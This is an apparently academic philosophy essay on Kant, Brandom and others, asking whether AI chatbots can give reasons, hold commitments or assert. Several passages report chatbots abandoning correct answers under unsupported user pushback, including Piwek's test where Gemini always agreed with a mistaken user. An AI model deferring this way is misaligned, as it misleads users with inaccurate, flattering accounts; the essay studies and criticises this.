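In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant says that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, including perceptions as well as thoughts. A representation that it could not accompany would be impossible, or at least "nothing to me". He requires only that I be able to add "I think" to each representation, not that I always do so.

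Boyle (2005), in *Kant and the Significance of Self-Consciousness*, reconstructs the argument, which Kant gets through in about a sentence:

1. When a thinker works out what to believe, she can take account only of considerations she is aware of.
2. To be aware of a consideration as a reason, and not merely to feel pushed towards a belief, she must be able to ask whether it warrants the belief, and her answer must affect what she believes.
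3. To ask this about something she sees, she must be able to recognise that she seems to see it, and so to distinguish how things seem from how they are.
4. Recognising this is a way of attaching "I think" to what she sees.
5. So a perception or thought gives her a reason only if she can attach "I think" to it.

The visitor to the widget factory illustrates the third step. Once he can think "these look red to me", he can ask whether they look red because of the lamps.

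Boyle himself raises two objections to this argument. The first is that reliabilists, who hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, will reject the first step, because a process can be reliable without the thinker knowing anything about it. The second is that the argument moves from thinking about the evidence to thinking about oneself without justifying the move. Carol can weigh the ringing of the bell against the engineer's test, and both are facts about the building, so it is unclear why she must also be able to think about her hearing the bell.

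To answer, Boyle turns to the question "Why do I think that?" He argues that any creature that makes judgements must understand this question, and that whatever it could not offer in reply is not among its grounds. But the question asks mainly for facts about the world, so the words "I think" might be an accident of grammar. Robert Brandom, for one, holds that a community could give and ask for reasons without having any word that does the work of "I". Boyle replies that "I think" resembles "it is true that". Adding either phrase to "the streets are wet" leaves what one says about the streets unchanged and makes explicit what one was already doing in judging it. His full argument goes like this:

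1. To think with concepts is to hold information in a form that is not tied to a particular situation or purpose.
2. Only a creature that can reflect explicitly on the grounds for judging something true can hold information in that form.
3. A creature that can reflect in this way already has the core of self-consciousness.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is open to doubt. A library catalogue holds information that people can use for any purpose, yet it doesn't reflect on anything. Boyle could reply that the people using the catalogue do the thinking, but that reply would not work against a program that used the catalogue for many purposes of its own.

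P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans took another route to a similar conclusion. A child can learn to say "That's red!" whenever somebody puts something red in front of her, but so can a parrot. According to Evans, to mean that the thing is red, the child must understand that it could be red while she was not perceiving it. For that she needs a rough theory of perception, on which she can see the thing only in decent light and with nothing in the way, and so she needs some idea of herself as a perceiver. Boyle points out that although the things the child thinks about can exist unperceived, it does not follow that she must think of them *as* able to do so. He still uses the argument to challenge anyone who rejects it to say what else separates the child from the parrot.

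### Stepping back

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the difference between having an impulse and having a reason. She writes of a lower animal that "its perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will", whereas people can turn their attention to the perceptions and desires themselves. In outline:

1. A self-conscious creature can notice its own impulses to believe and to act.
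2. When it notices an impulse, the impulse no longer settles the matter, and the creature has to ask whether to go along with it.
3. In asking this, it is asking for a reason.
4. An impulse provides a reason if the creature endorses it on reflection, since "reason", for Korsgaard, means "reflective success".
5. So only creatures that can reflect on their impulses have reasons in this sense.

Ben, who left because everyone around him was leaving, could have used this ability. If he had noticed his urge to follow his colleagues, he could have asked whether their leaving was evidence of a fire.

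Korsgaard recognizes that she needs to explain how anyone decides whether to endorse an impulse. If endorsement requires a further reason, that reason needs endorsing too. She answers that people endorse impulses in light of identities they value, such as being a parent or a doctor, and ultimately being human. Critics reply that she also wants us to be free to question any claim to authority over us, and that it is hard to see why this freedom should stop at our identities.

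Boyle shares Korsgaard's conclusion but thinks her talk of "backing up" is more a metaphor than an argument. The metaphor also describes perception oddly, as if seeing something always brought an urge to believe it. A straight stick looks bent in a glass of water, but somebody who knows about the illusion may feel no urge to believe that it is bent.

Colin McGinn and Sydney Shoemaker offer the more practical argument that people have to know what they believe in order to correct it. Boyle objects that an unreflective mechanism might keep beliefs consistent just as well. He also asks how knowing about a belief would help to change it. If I concluded that one of my beliefs was unfounded and still had to find a way to get rid of it, I could hardly have been reasoning about what to believe. The Kantian needs an account on which assessing a belief as one's own already bears on whether one holds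 it.

### Burge on why reasons need an "I"

Tyler Burge comes closest to giving one. He is interested in *critical reasoning*, in which a person assesses reasons as reasons. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* sets out his argument that critical reasoners must be entitled to their beliefs about their own thoughts. As that paper explains, such beliefs are an essential part of critical reasoning, and the whole cannot be reasonable if an essential part is not. In a later essay, which Marcus quotes at length, Burge argues that critical reasoners also need the concept "I":

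1. Judging an attitude unreasonable must sometimes give a thinker an immediate reason to change it. If she always needed a further premise telling her to apply her judgement, she would never get round to applying it.
2. Judging somebody else's attitude unreasonable does not have this effect.
3. So fully understanding what reasons are includes distinguishing the attitudes on which her judgements bear immediately from all the others.
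4. The concept "I" marks this distinction.
5. So only a thinker who has the concept "I" fully understands what reasons are.

Carol may think Ben's belief that there is a fire is unreasonable, and she may tell him so, but she has nothing to change in her own mind. If she came to think her own belief was unreasonable, she would have a reason to give it up.

This conclusion is more modest than Kant's. Burge thinks that many animals have reasons and reason from them without fully understanding what reasons are. Boyle still doubts that the result is very interesting, because if critical reasoning by definition uses concepts such as *reason* and *belief*, it's no surprise that a critical reasoner must be able to think of beliefs as hers. *Deliberation and the First Person* grants that people have reflective control over their actions, and that this takes self-consciousness, but denies that they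 have similar control over their beliefs. If so, Carol needs the concept "I" to decide whether to stay at her desk, but not to conclude that there is no fire.

### Judgement that is self-conscious from the start

Other Kantians think that it is a mistake to picture reflection as something a thinker adds to beliefs she already has. John McDowell begins with an animal running away from danger:

1. The animal responds to something that is in fact a reason to run.
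2. To respond to the danger *as* a reason, it would have to be able to step back from its inclination and ask whether this danger, here and now, is reason enough.
3. Asking this takes concepts that the creature can apply to its own inclinations.
4. So only a self-conscious creature responds to reasons as such.

A person who bolts without thinking still has this capacity, and McDowell holds that it shapes how she perceives and acts even when she isn't reflecting. On his view, reason changes what perceiving and wanting are, rather than adding a layer on top of an animal mind.

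Sebastian Rödl goes further in *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (2018) and does away with the step back altogether:

1. To judge that the streets are wet is to hold that it is right to judge so.
2. Holding this cannot be a second judgement about the first. If it were, the first would already be a judgement without it, and the second would need a third.
3. So anyone who judges understands herself, in that very act, to be judging rightly.
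4. "I think the streets are wet" therefore adds no further thought to "the streets are wet".

This stops the kind of regress that kept Achilles writing down new premises, because there is no separate state to connect to the judgement. But it makes the first step very demanding. A two-year-old who says that the dog has gone can be right or wrong about the dog, but a critic would dispute that she also has any view about whether it is right to judge so.

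Marcus defends a related view by asking what it takes to put premises together. Someone asks him whether he has ever been to a landlocked country, and he says no. Yet he knows that he has been to Switzerland and that Switzerland is landlocked. In another of his examples, Bob is fishing a bit of eggshell out of a frittata mixture for that evening's potluck when his boss orders him to fly to Duluth that day. Bob is so angry that he goes on fishing for a full minute before he realises there is no point. In both cases the thinker has all the information he needs. What he lacks, Marcus argues, is this:

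1. To infer a conclusion from several premises, a thinker must hold them together in mind.
2. One more belief would not bring them together, because he could be just as cut off from that belief.
3. A bare disposition to draw the conclusion would not do it either. A demon could have implanted one that mirrored logic perfectly, and the thinker would still not understand why the conclusion followed.
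4. The premises are together when he can speak from the point of view of both, with no possibility that one of them turns out to be somebody else's belief.
5. So what holds them together is his consciousness of them as his own.

Marcus adds that somebody who has the premises together in this way, and understands them, cannot fail to believe the conclusion, and he thinks no causal mechanism could explain this necessity. But if failing to believe the conclusion is itself enough to make someone count as distracted or confused, the necessity comes from how he defines having premises together, and we learn little from it about self-consciousness. The last step is also doubtful, because being able to say "I believe both of these" could be a result of the two beliefs being together rather than what brings them together.

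### Does this ask too much of ordinary thought?

People rarely think about their own thinking. Butterfill's woman runs for the last bus without any view about her reasons, and Luke works out where Drew is hiding although he may not have the concept of a reason. The standard reply is that self-consciousness is a capacity that people need not exercise all the time. Rousse describes everyday life as proceeding without deliberation until something breaks down or another person objects. People can then step back and either defend what they were doing or change it.

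This deals fairly well with the woman at the bus stop, who could explain herself if she had to. It doesn't help with Luke if he doesn't yet have the capacity. McDowell can say that Luke responds to reasons but not to reasons as such. Marcus thinks recent philosophers have made the human mind seem *less* intellectual than it is, and he says his subject is only the kind of reasoning in which a thinker sees what else must be true. But restricting his subject in this way reduces his disagreement with those who say that Luke reasons in some other way.

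The demand also has consequences for some adults. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, observes that some theories of thought and experience commit their supporters to unpalatable claims about people with seriously diminished rational capacities. She discusses McDowell's account of experience as one such theory.

It is also unclear how a capacity makes a difference when nobody is using it. It might show in what would stop the woman from running, such as hearing that the bus is out of service, but a dog will also stop chasing a ball when it sees that you still have it in your hand. The woman is sensitive to far more considerations than the dog, but that looks like a difference of degree, and McDowell and Marcus need a difference in kind.

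### Kornblith's objection

Hilary Kornblith rejects the importance that philosophers give to reflection. He made the case in *On Reflection* (2012), and it combines an argument from psychology with a regress:

1. Philosophers ask for reflection because unreflective beliefs may rest on unreliable processes.
2. Reflection is a process too, and experiments suggest that it is often unreliable.
3. If a belief is in order only when the thinker has checked it by reflection, the beliefs she forms while reflecting need checking as well, and so on without end.
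4. If those beliefs are in order without a check, the original belief could have been too.

In *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, Kornblith calls reflecting on one's beliefs "a mixed bag" and accuses his opponents of believing in "second-order magic". He also argues that when we ask ourselves why we believe something, we often confabulate without realizing it, citing grounds that had nothing to do with the belief.

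The regress refutes the view that each belief needs an actual act of reflection, but not the view that a thinker must be able to reflect, because one ability can cover any number of beliefs. Smithies, replying to Kornblith, appeals to his own theory that justification depends on whether a belief could survive ideal critical reflection, even if no one has tested it. Rödl and Marcus avoid the regress by denying that self-consciousness is a second mental state. Korsgaard's view is more vulnerable to the regress because she separates the impulse from the verdict on it.

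As for unreliability, Ambardekar (2024) notes that Kornblith takes reliability to be the only thing that gives a process epistemic value. Boyle and McDowell claim that nobody could respond to reasons as such without the capacity for reflection, not that reflection makes people right more often. Someone who reflects badly still has that capacity, just as a poor speller can still spell, and we can call his spelling poor only because he is trying to get it right.

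Confabulation is harder to deal with. Boyle says that a thinker's grounds include only what she could offer in answer to "Why do I think that?" But if people regularly offer considerations that played no part in producing their beliefs, their answers are a bad guide to what moved them. A defender can reply that a person who gives an answer commits herself to that ground from then on, so she ought to drop the belief if the ground fails. This seems right about what she does next, but it concedes that she may not have formed the belief for that reason.

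### What Rousse asks of a machine

Rousse applies this tradition to AI. His main example is a person who sees the sky darken, smells rain, watches pedestrians hurry past and sees the window of a food truck close. To judge that the truck is closed, she must take these impressions as evidence for that claim, commit herself to its truth and be ready to withdraw it. Rousse divides this readiness into six capacities. The table shows how each applies to the food truck.

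| Capacity | At the food truck |
|---|---|
| Guiding oneself by the rules of a practice | She knows what counts as being open and how people order |
| Turning experience into a commitment about what is so | She concludes that the truck is closed |
| Keeping the commitment over time | She still holds it when a friend asks ten minutes later |
| Registering conflicts with other commitments and new evidence | She notices people walking away with hot food |
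| Revising the commitment when it proves mistaken, and caring to | She admits that the truck was open all along and that she misread the window |
| Accounting for all this to others | She tells her friend why she thought so and what changed her mind |

In Rousse's example of withdrawing the judgement, the sky clears and the window reopens. She was right the first time, and the world has changed. He needs a case where she was wrong, since the distinction that matters most to him is between revising a commitment because it was mistaken and merely shifting state in response to new input.

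Suppose a chatbot says that the truck is closed, and the user says that it is open. The chatbot replies that the user is right and that it made a mistake. Rousse thinks this reply suits the conversation but doesn't withdraw a commitment. He points out that current models often accept a correction even when their original answer was right and the user gave no support for the challenge. Training on human preferences encourages this, he says, by rewarding deference. A system committed to its answers would sometimes defend them or ask for evidence.

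This is good evidence against a model that gives way to everyone. A model that kept its answer under mere pressure but dropped it when shown a photograph of the open window would pass the test Rousse proposes. He could still ask whether it dropped the answer *because* the answer was wrong, since he says this "because" refers to a relation that goes beyond causal updating. But people's changes of mind also have causes. If the relation affects how the change happens, experiments can look for that effect in both people and machines. If it has no effect, it is unclear how we know that people have it.

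Rousse also lists what engineers would have to build. The system would have to store its claims as lasting positions, detect conflicts among them, and resolve those conflicts because it was oriented towards truth, not because one resolution made for a smoother reply. It would also have to revise its positions when it ran into an error, without waiting for its developers to retrain it. He considers research on belief revision and continual learning a partial step, but not sufficient. The orientation towards truth is the least clear requirement, because Rousse describes it, in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, as "giving a damn" about what is so. He mentions speculation that a system might have the competence of a self-conscious agent without having any experiences, and says such a system could not give a damn. So it is unclear whether a machine without experiences could meet all his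 conditions.

### Kant's architecture as a program

Richard Evans, of Imperial College London, has tried to build part of Kant's theory into software. He describes his "Apperception Engine" in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The program receives a stream of sensor readings and must construct a theory that explains them as the behaviour of lasting objects that change according to general laws. Any such theory is allowed if it satisfies conditions of unity taken from Kant. For example, all the objects must belong to one space, and the theory must include a causal rule for every change of state.

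In one example, two sensors produce readings that stand for shades of grey. The program sorts the shades into two classes, p and q, then adds a third, unobserved sensor and arranges the three in a ring. Two rules explain the whole sequence: a sensor in state q goes to state p at the next step, and its neighbour on the right goes to q. An alternative theory that puts every shade into class p, so that nothing ever changes, also satisfies the unity conditions. The program rejects it only because Evans also built in a preference for finer distinctions.

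In *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) and *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), Evans and colleagues report that the program did much better than neural-network baselines in a range of domains, and that it did noticeably worse when they removed any of the unity conditions. So at least this version of Kantian unity improves a machine's performance.

Evans says plainly that the program implements no aspect of self-consciousness. Kant distinguished connecting one's representations into a whole from being able to attach "I think" to each of them, and he held that the second depends on the first. Evans has attempted only the first. He plans to let the program perceive some of its own activity and construct a theory to explain what it perceives. On Boyle's and Rousse's view, this would still leave out the important part, because the program would know about its beliefs in the way that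 Marcus's second man knows what he thinks of his brother. In the same volume, Sorin Baiasu concludes that we are not yet warranted in claiming that programs on Kantian lines are cognitive agents, and not merely as good as people at certain verbal reasoning tasks.

### Which steps would exclude machines

Very few of these steps involve anything that only a living thing could have. Boyle's arguments require a thinker to distinguish how things seem from how they are, and to understand the question of why it thinks something. Burge's would require a machine's negative judgment of its own conclusion to bear directly on whether it keeps that conclusion, in a way that its judgment of a user's conclusion would not. Fluent use of the word "I" does not prove that a machine meets this requirement, but nothing in the argument rules out a machine that does. These arguments describe what a machine would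 need but give little guidance on how to build one.

Marcus appears to set a stricter requirement when he says that biological mechanisms cannot explain why a clear-headed thinker must accept a conclusion. If this excluded machines because they run on mechanisms, it would also exclude brains. He says only that artefacts that imitate human conversation are "not necessarily" reasoners. Rödl's view offers engineers the least guidance, because it denies that self-consciousness is an additional state that someone could install. This does not show that no machine could judge.

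If caring requires experience, the requirement that a system care about being wrong would exclude every machine that has no experiences. Whether a machine could have them is a separate question, which Rousse treats as empirical. His objection that a model starts each conversation afresh, by contrast, applies to how developers deploy a system, which they can change. He adds that full accountability also depends on other people recognising the system as a participant in their practices, which no change to the system alone could bring about.

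## The view that having reasons means being answerable in a social practice

Rousse treats recognition by other people as only one of several conditions, but other philosophers start from it. They hold that Carol has reasons for staying at her desk because she belongs to a practice in which people ask one another for reasons and hold one another to the answers.

### Sellars and the tie shop

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars introduced the idea in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that when we say somebody knows something, we are placing her claim in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say or fail to. We are not describing a state she is in, as we do when we say she has a fever.

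One of his examples is a tie salesman called John, who has always judged colours in daylight. After electric lighting is installed in his shop, John tells a friend that a certain tie is green, then finds out in the street that it is blue. In time he learns to say, indoors, that such a tie only *looks* green. According to Sellars, John is now withholding a claim he feels inclined to make, which he can do only because he already knows how to make the claim outright and when to trust it. So even the seemingly plain report "this is green" depends on knowing something about lamps and daylight. Sellars concluded that the report expresses knowledge only if it is a reliable sign of something green and the speaker knows that it is.

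Robert Brandom, who built a theory of meaning on Sellars's idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994), dropped the last requirement. He allows that a speaker may know something without being able to vouch for her own reliability, as long as someone else who keeps track of her claims can. When Ben says that Carol *knows* the alarm is a test, he attributes the claim to her, treats her as justified in making it, and endorses it himself.

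### The parrot and the person

Brandom's best-known example is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things. The parrot may be as accurate as any person. But *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) explains that a person who calls something red is also committed to its having a colour, and can't go on to call it green all over. Nothing follows from the squawk for the parrot. We can infer from it that something red is nearby, just as we can from a photocell, but in Brandom's terms the parrot labels things but doesn't describe them. Evans thought the child differed from the parrot because she had a rough theory of perception, whereas for Brandom the difference is that she can use what she says as a premise.

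Some of a claim's implications concern what to do. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who says the right words without yet meaning them. The child walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, but does not think of grabbing his favourite toy and running.

In a recent lecture, Brandom (2025), in *Reasoning and Representing*, separates what a speaker says, for instance that cats are mammals, from her saying it, which is something she does. Saying it changes her standing with other people, and Brandom describes this standing with three terms:

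- *Commitment.* A speaker who asserts something is bound to it and to whatever follows from it, even if she hasn't noticed what follows.
- *Entitlement.* A speaker is entitled to a claim if she is in a position to justify it, or if nobody has yet given her cause to.
- *Incompatibility.* Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other.

Someone who claims that a wire is pure copper is committed to the claim that it conducts electricity, and can't be entitled to claim that it is pure aluminium. She can still be *committed* to both the copper and aluminium claims, as people are whenever they contradict themselves. Brandom also uses incompatibility to define entailment: p entails q if everything incompatible with q is incompatible with p. So "it is copper" entails "it conducts", because anything incompatible with the wire conducting is also incompatible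 with it being copper.

The step from the bell to the fire is weaker. Someone who says that the alarm is ringing is normally entitled to conclude that there is a fire, but she doesn't contradict herself if she declines to. The caretaker's news about the test removes this entitlement, even though a test and a fire are compatible. Undercutting evidence therefore fits naturally into Brandom's scheme.

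### Keeping score on Carol

Brandom borrows the word "scorekeeping" from the philosopher David Lewis. Everyone in a conversation keeps a running record of what the others are committed and entitled to, and each new remark changes it. Suppose the bell is ringing, and Ben is keeping score on Carol.

| What they say | What Carol is committed to | Whether she is entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
| Carol: "It's only a test." | The alarm is a test, and the bell is no sign of a fire | Yes, since nobody has raised a doubt |
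| Ben: "They moved the test to Thursday." | The same | Not until she answers him |
| If she defends it: "The caretaker moved it back this morning." | The same, and that the caretaker moved it back | Yes, and Ben can check with the caretaker |
| If she withdraws it: "Then I was wrong." | That she was wrong to call it a test | Yes, if Ben is right about Thursday |

Carol could also have defended her claim by saying that she can see the engineer from her desk. That defence depends on her being a reliable observer. If she withdraws the claim and stays in her chair, Ben can fairly ask her why.

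Ben's record of Carol's commitments doesn't have to match hers. Suppose she tells him that the engineer is in the basement testing the alarm, and Ben knows that the engineer is her cousin Paul. Carol would deny that Paul is in the basement. Ben still counts her as committed to that claim, because it follows from what she said together with a fact she doesn't know. He distinguishes the commitments she acknowledges from those she has actually undertaken. Brandom uses this distinction to answer critics who accuse him of reducing being answerable to being treated as answerable.

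### The same exchange with a chatbot

Suppose Ben puts his question to a chatbot that can read the building's calendar, and it answers that the alarm is a test. He objects that the test is on Thursday. The chatbot either cites a notice from this morning that moved it back, or apologises and advises him to leave. The conversation could match the one with Carol almost word for word, and Ben could fill in the same table.

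A chatbot may simply be bad at giving reasons and answering for them. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, asked two chatbots for the product of two large numbers and then disputed their answers. Gemini always agreed that the user was right, even when he clearly wasn't, and ChatGPT-4o answered every challenge by saying it would compute the result again. Piwek thinks a speaker cares how others assess what she says and assesses what they say in turn. Both models are long out of date, and a newer one that checked its arithmetic and then stood by its answer would pass his test, though he could still doubt that it cared how others assessed what it said.

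The more lasting differences appear after the conversation ends. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* examines a single answer from Claude about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether it gives reasons. On Brandom's account, giving reasons would bind the speaker to the way it repairs or withdraws what it has said. If Carol misleads Ben about the alarm, he will trust her less next week, and she will have to explain herself. A chatbot without memory starts the next conversation with a clean record. It may also be telling someone on the floor below, at the same moment, that the fire is real. It isn't clear whose score Ben should keep, since the candidates include the model, this one conversation and the company that runs the service.

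Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

### The case against machines

Sparrow and Flenady think that this is how things have to be. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it, including the responsibility to justify it.
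2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs do not by themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.
4. So a machine's output can justify a belief only where some person vouches for it.

They rest the second premise mainly on wide agreement among writers on AI ethics, but they also offer their own explanation. On their account, we could hold a machine responsible only if it made sense to suppose that it felt remorse, and we tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces and voices. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet was sorry. They point out that their larger argument doesn't need this explanation if the reader accepts the premise on other grounds.

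Sparrow and Flenady say that people often fail to notice the human guarantor because somebody has usually vouched for a machine long before we use it. That person need not fully understand how the machine works, since having watched it get things right for a long time may be enough. But she can't pass the responsibility on to the machine. If it turns out to be wrong and she says "the machine said so", she has offered an excuse for her belief, not a justification.

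Their third step is too strong. They write that the machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it, yet they accept Brandom's point that we can learn from a parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. A hiker who finds an abandoned thermometer and sees that it agrees with her own has some evidence about the temperature, no matter who left it there. They can reply that she is now vouching for it herself. That makes their claim nearly true by definition, but they still seem right on the narrower point that getting evidence from an instrument differs from taking somebody's word.

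They also argue that ChatGPT may lack the concept *red* because it can say that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so if someone connected a language model to one, the only part of their complaint left would be that nobody could hold the model responsible for driving through a red light.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet also uses the word "commitment", but in a different sense. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can bear commitments. In his view, such an agent must have thoughts that mean something *to it* and must be able to regard its actions as its own, and language models lack both. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading means something only to us. Keshet thinks a model's text is like that reading. The same question can get different answers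 because a model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has assigned, but he insists that this variation is not choice.

He is right that randomness doesn't amount to choosing, but it doesn't exclude choosing either, and operators can switch it off by always taking the most probable token. His better example is a model that declares in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, defends breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. This is a failing by Brandom's standard, but someone could test for it by showing the model both passages and checking whether it withdraws one or explains how the cases differ, and whether it sticks to that answer afterwards.

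Keshet holds that an agent's thoughts must already mean something to it before it can commit itself to anything. Brandom would reject this, because he thinks words and thoughts get their content from the commitments people undertake and attribute. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) regard Brandom's approach as an advantage when the speaker is a machine, because one can ask what its sentences mean without first settling whether it has a mind.

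Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, bases his case on Jürgen Habermas's work. For Habermas, someone who speaks to reach an understanding claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate to say it, and that she means it. These claims draw on her relations to the physical world, to other people and to her own inner life. Monti argues that a chatbot has none of these relations, so it can only echo claims that people made in its training text.

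Monti also distinguishes adapting to what a user says from re-orienting oneself by norms. A chatbot corrects a mistake when a user points it out and changes its style on request. But if its developers ban certain words, Monti says, it can't use them, and it can't contest or revise the ban. Human speakers can ask whether a rule they have been following is a good one, and change what they do because of the answer.

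The example shows less than he wants, because many chatbots can write a decent argument against a rule they operate under, and so can contest it at least in words. They usually can't get the rule changed by arguing, but neither can a clerk whose employer forbids certain phrases in letters to customers, though the clerk can resign or follow the rule while thinking it silly. A better test would use a norm that a chatbot applies without a filter forcing it to, such as a standard for fair summaries. We could check whether criticism of that standard changes how the chatbot summarises from then on, including in cases the critic never mentioned. Passing would not give the chatbot the relations to the world that Monti thinks it lacks, but it would show more than adaptation to the last message.

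Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, concedes the most about chatbots' behaviour. He grants that they offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract what they have said, but denies that they assert anything. He argues that they conform to the patterns of inference without following its norms, because they have learned only which words tend to go together. He rejects the proposal that a chatbot is an early-stage speaker, like a small child, arguing that the child has partly grasped the right norms while the chatbot has mastered norms of another kind. He prefers to say that users play a game of make-believe, treating the chatbot's outputs as though they came from a responsible speaker.

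But if a model reliably moves from "copper" to "conducts" and drops the second claim when it has to drop the first, we can describe it as tracking which words go together or as tracking what follows from what. Sambrotta needs a reason to regard only the first description as the real one. Facts about how the model works won't provide it, because we could also describe a person's inferences in terms of neurons. He says the model lacks a normative status. On Brandom's theory, though, such statuses depend on how participants treat one another, so we need to ask whether they could ever rightly treat a machine as one of them.

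### Could a practice admit a machine?

Brandom himself discusses artificial intelligence in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), where he asks whether an algorithm could build the ability to give and ask for reasons from simpler abilities, none of which requires language. If it could, a machine that ran the algorithm would really be talking.

Brandom thinks it implausible that an algorithm could build the skill of revising beliefs from abilities that don't need language. A new belief may bear on any of the beliefs someone already has, and she has to know which of them she can leave alone. He borrows an example from Jerry Fodor, who calls every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" for as long as Fodor's refrigerator is on. When Fodor switches it off, every particle stops being a fridgeon, and sensible people ignore the change. But they can't work from a fixed list of properties to ignore, because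 even a very odd one could matter in the right circumstances. People learn this skill through training, in which a teacher corrects a learner who is already disposed to respond to correction.

Language models don't fit either side of this contrast well. They owe their abilities to training, but a trained model is also an algorithm whose steps are additions and multiplications, which don't require language. Brandom was too pessimistic about algorithms if a model can work out which of its claims a piece of news affects, and otherwise his objection stands. The objection concerns something a machine would have to be able to do, and in making it he doesn't mention bodies or experiences. Sambrotta notes that at least one recent proposal, by Ryan Simonelli, separates the conceptual understanding Brandom calls sapience from conscious awareness.

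Using Brandom's materials, one can construct an argument for admitting machines:

1. Being committed to a claim is a status, and people have it because participants in a practice recognise one another as having it.
2. To take part, one must be able to acknowledge commitments, defend or withdraw them, and keep score on others.
3. Neither of these conditions mentions what a participant is made of.
4. So a machine that could do all this would have commitments if it belonged to a practice that held it to its word.

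Suppose Ben's office had an assistant that kept the same identity and memory with everybody in the building, so that on Friday it remembered what it had said on Monday. When it was wrong about the alarm, staff would rely on it less, and it would have to earn back their trust. It would refuse to drop a claim just because someone sounded annoyed, and it might remind Ben that he was the one who told it about Thursday. This assistant would have most of what was missing from the earlier exchange.

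Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that current models are real participants in this practice and are sensitive to its norms, because people draw inferences from what the models say and correct their mistakes. When a model says that the capital of France is Paris, for example, people conclude that Paris is in France and reject the claim that Lyon is the capital. But Leighton thinks the model doesn't *own* those norms, because it doesn't treat its claims as commitments for which others can hold it to account. This describes the chatbot without a memory quite well. The office assistant is harder to classify, because it would do everything we ordinarily rely on to judge that a colleague owns what she says.

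Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to test for ownership. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he holds that a commitment is more than a disposition. Someone disposed to scroll through social media for hours need not think she should, while someone committed to doing more about climate change may do very little, provided she criticises herself for it, accepts criticism from others and is prepared to do better. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system has such a commitment exactly when it can keep performing as well as its resources allow by changing how it thinks as its own limitations change. For instance, if engineers halved the time an assistant had for each answer, and it was committed to accuracy, it might check fewer claims but choose the ones that mattered most. The strength of the commitment depends on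 which limitations cause it to fail.

One advantage of the proposed test is that researchers can apply it without first finding beliefs inside a neural network. But a determined burglar also adapts when he has less time, and this alone doesn't show that he thinks he *ought* to burgle houses. The test seems better at detecting a firmly held aim than a standard by which the system would accept criticism.

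### Being treated as answerable and being answerable

If having reasons depends on how a community treats someone, it is hard to see how a community could be wrong about who has them, yet communities have been wrong. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow executed for killing a child, treating her as answerable when she wasn't. The opposite mistake has been far more common. Slave-owning societies, for example, often refused to hear the testimony of slaves, even though slaves had reasons for what they believed and did.

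One of Brandom's two replies is that recognition has to go both ways. In his example, I may think I am a good chess player, but whether I am depends on players whose judgement I recognise and who recognise me in return. The sow recognised nobody's authority and could not dispute the charge. But slaves argued with their owners, gave them information and received orders that made sense only if they could understand them, so the owners were already relying on the slaves having a standing that the owners' law denied.

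Brandom's other reply comes from the way Ben keeps score. Ben distinguishes what Carol thinks she is committed to from what she is really committed to, and he can do the same with a whole community. No official scorekeeper settles the matter, so the fact that everybody treats a machine as answerable never implies that it is. Brandom compares this to the common law, where a judge decides what a precedent requires and later judges may decide that she was wrong. Anyone who says that a machine is answerable is making a claim within the practice, which others can ask her to defend.

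This lets communities make mistakes, but it gives us no neutral way to check whether a community is mistaken about machines. It also casts doubt on the idea that recognition is what gives someone reasons. We explain why the court was wrong about the sow by citing what she couldn't do, and why the slave-owners were wrong by citing what the people they owned plainly could. If abilities like these make recognition appropriate, someone might have reasons just by having the abilities, before anyone recognises her.

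Brandom would say that this leaves out what makes an exercise of those abilities *correct*. A lone creature that moved from "copper" to "conducts" would have a habit, and nothing about the habit alone could make a departure from it a mistake. That requires a practice in which some moves count as wrong. But such a practice already exists for the languages that chatbots use. A machine can get the inference from "copper" to "conducts" right or wrong by the standards of that practice, even if nobody has yet agreed to hold it responsible for what it says.

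## The view that being guided by the right considerations is enough

Butterfill's woman, who ran for the last bus, was guided by good reasons but had no view about what they were. Boghossian would want to know whether she took anything to support running, and a Kantian would want to know whether she could have asked herself why she was doing it. Other philosophers think we already know enough to say that she responded to reasons. On their view, a creature responds to reasons if the right considerations flexibly guide what it thinks and does, even if it has no thought about what those considerations support.

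### Acting for reasons without deliberating

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012), start from the fact that deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. Carol might stop to think about the bell because a mistake could kill her, and not bother to think about which pen to pick up. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deliberate for reasons.
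2. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, then deliberating for a reason would require deliberating about whether to deliberate, and so on without end.
3. So people can act for reasons, and begin to deliberate for reasons, without deliberating first.

One could answer that the woman at the bus stop only needs to be *able* to deliberate. Arpaly and Schroeder think this raises a similar problem, since the deliberation she could have done would also have to respond to reasons. They conclude that some process other than deliberation must already be sensitive to reasons.

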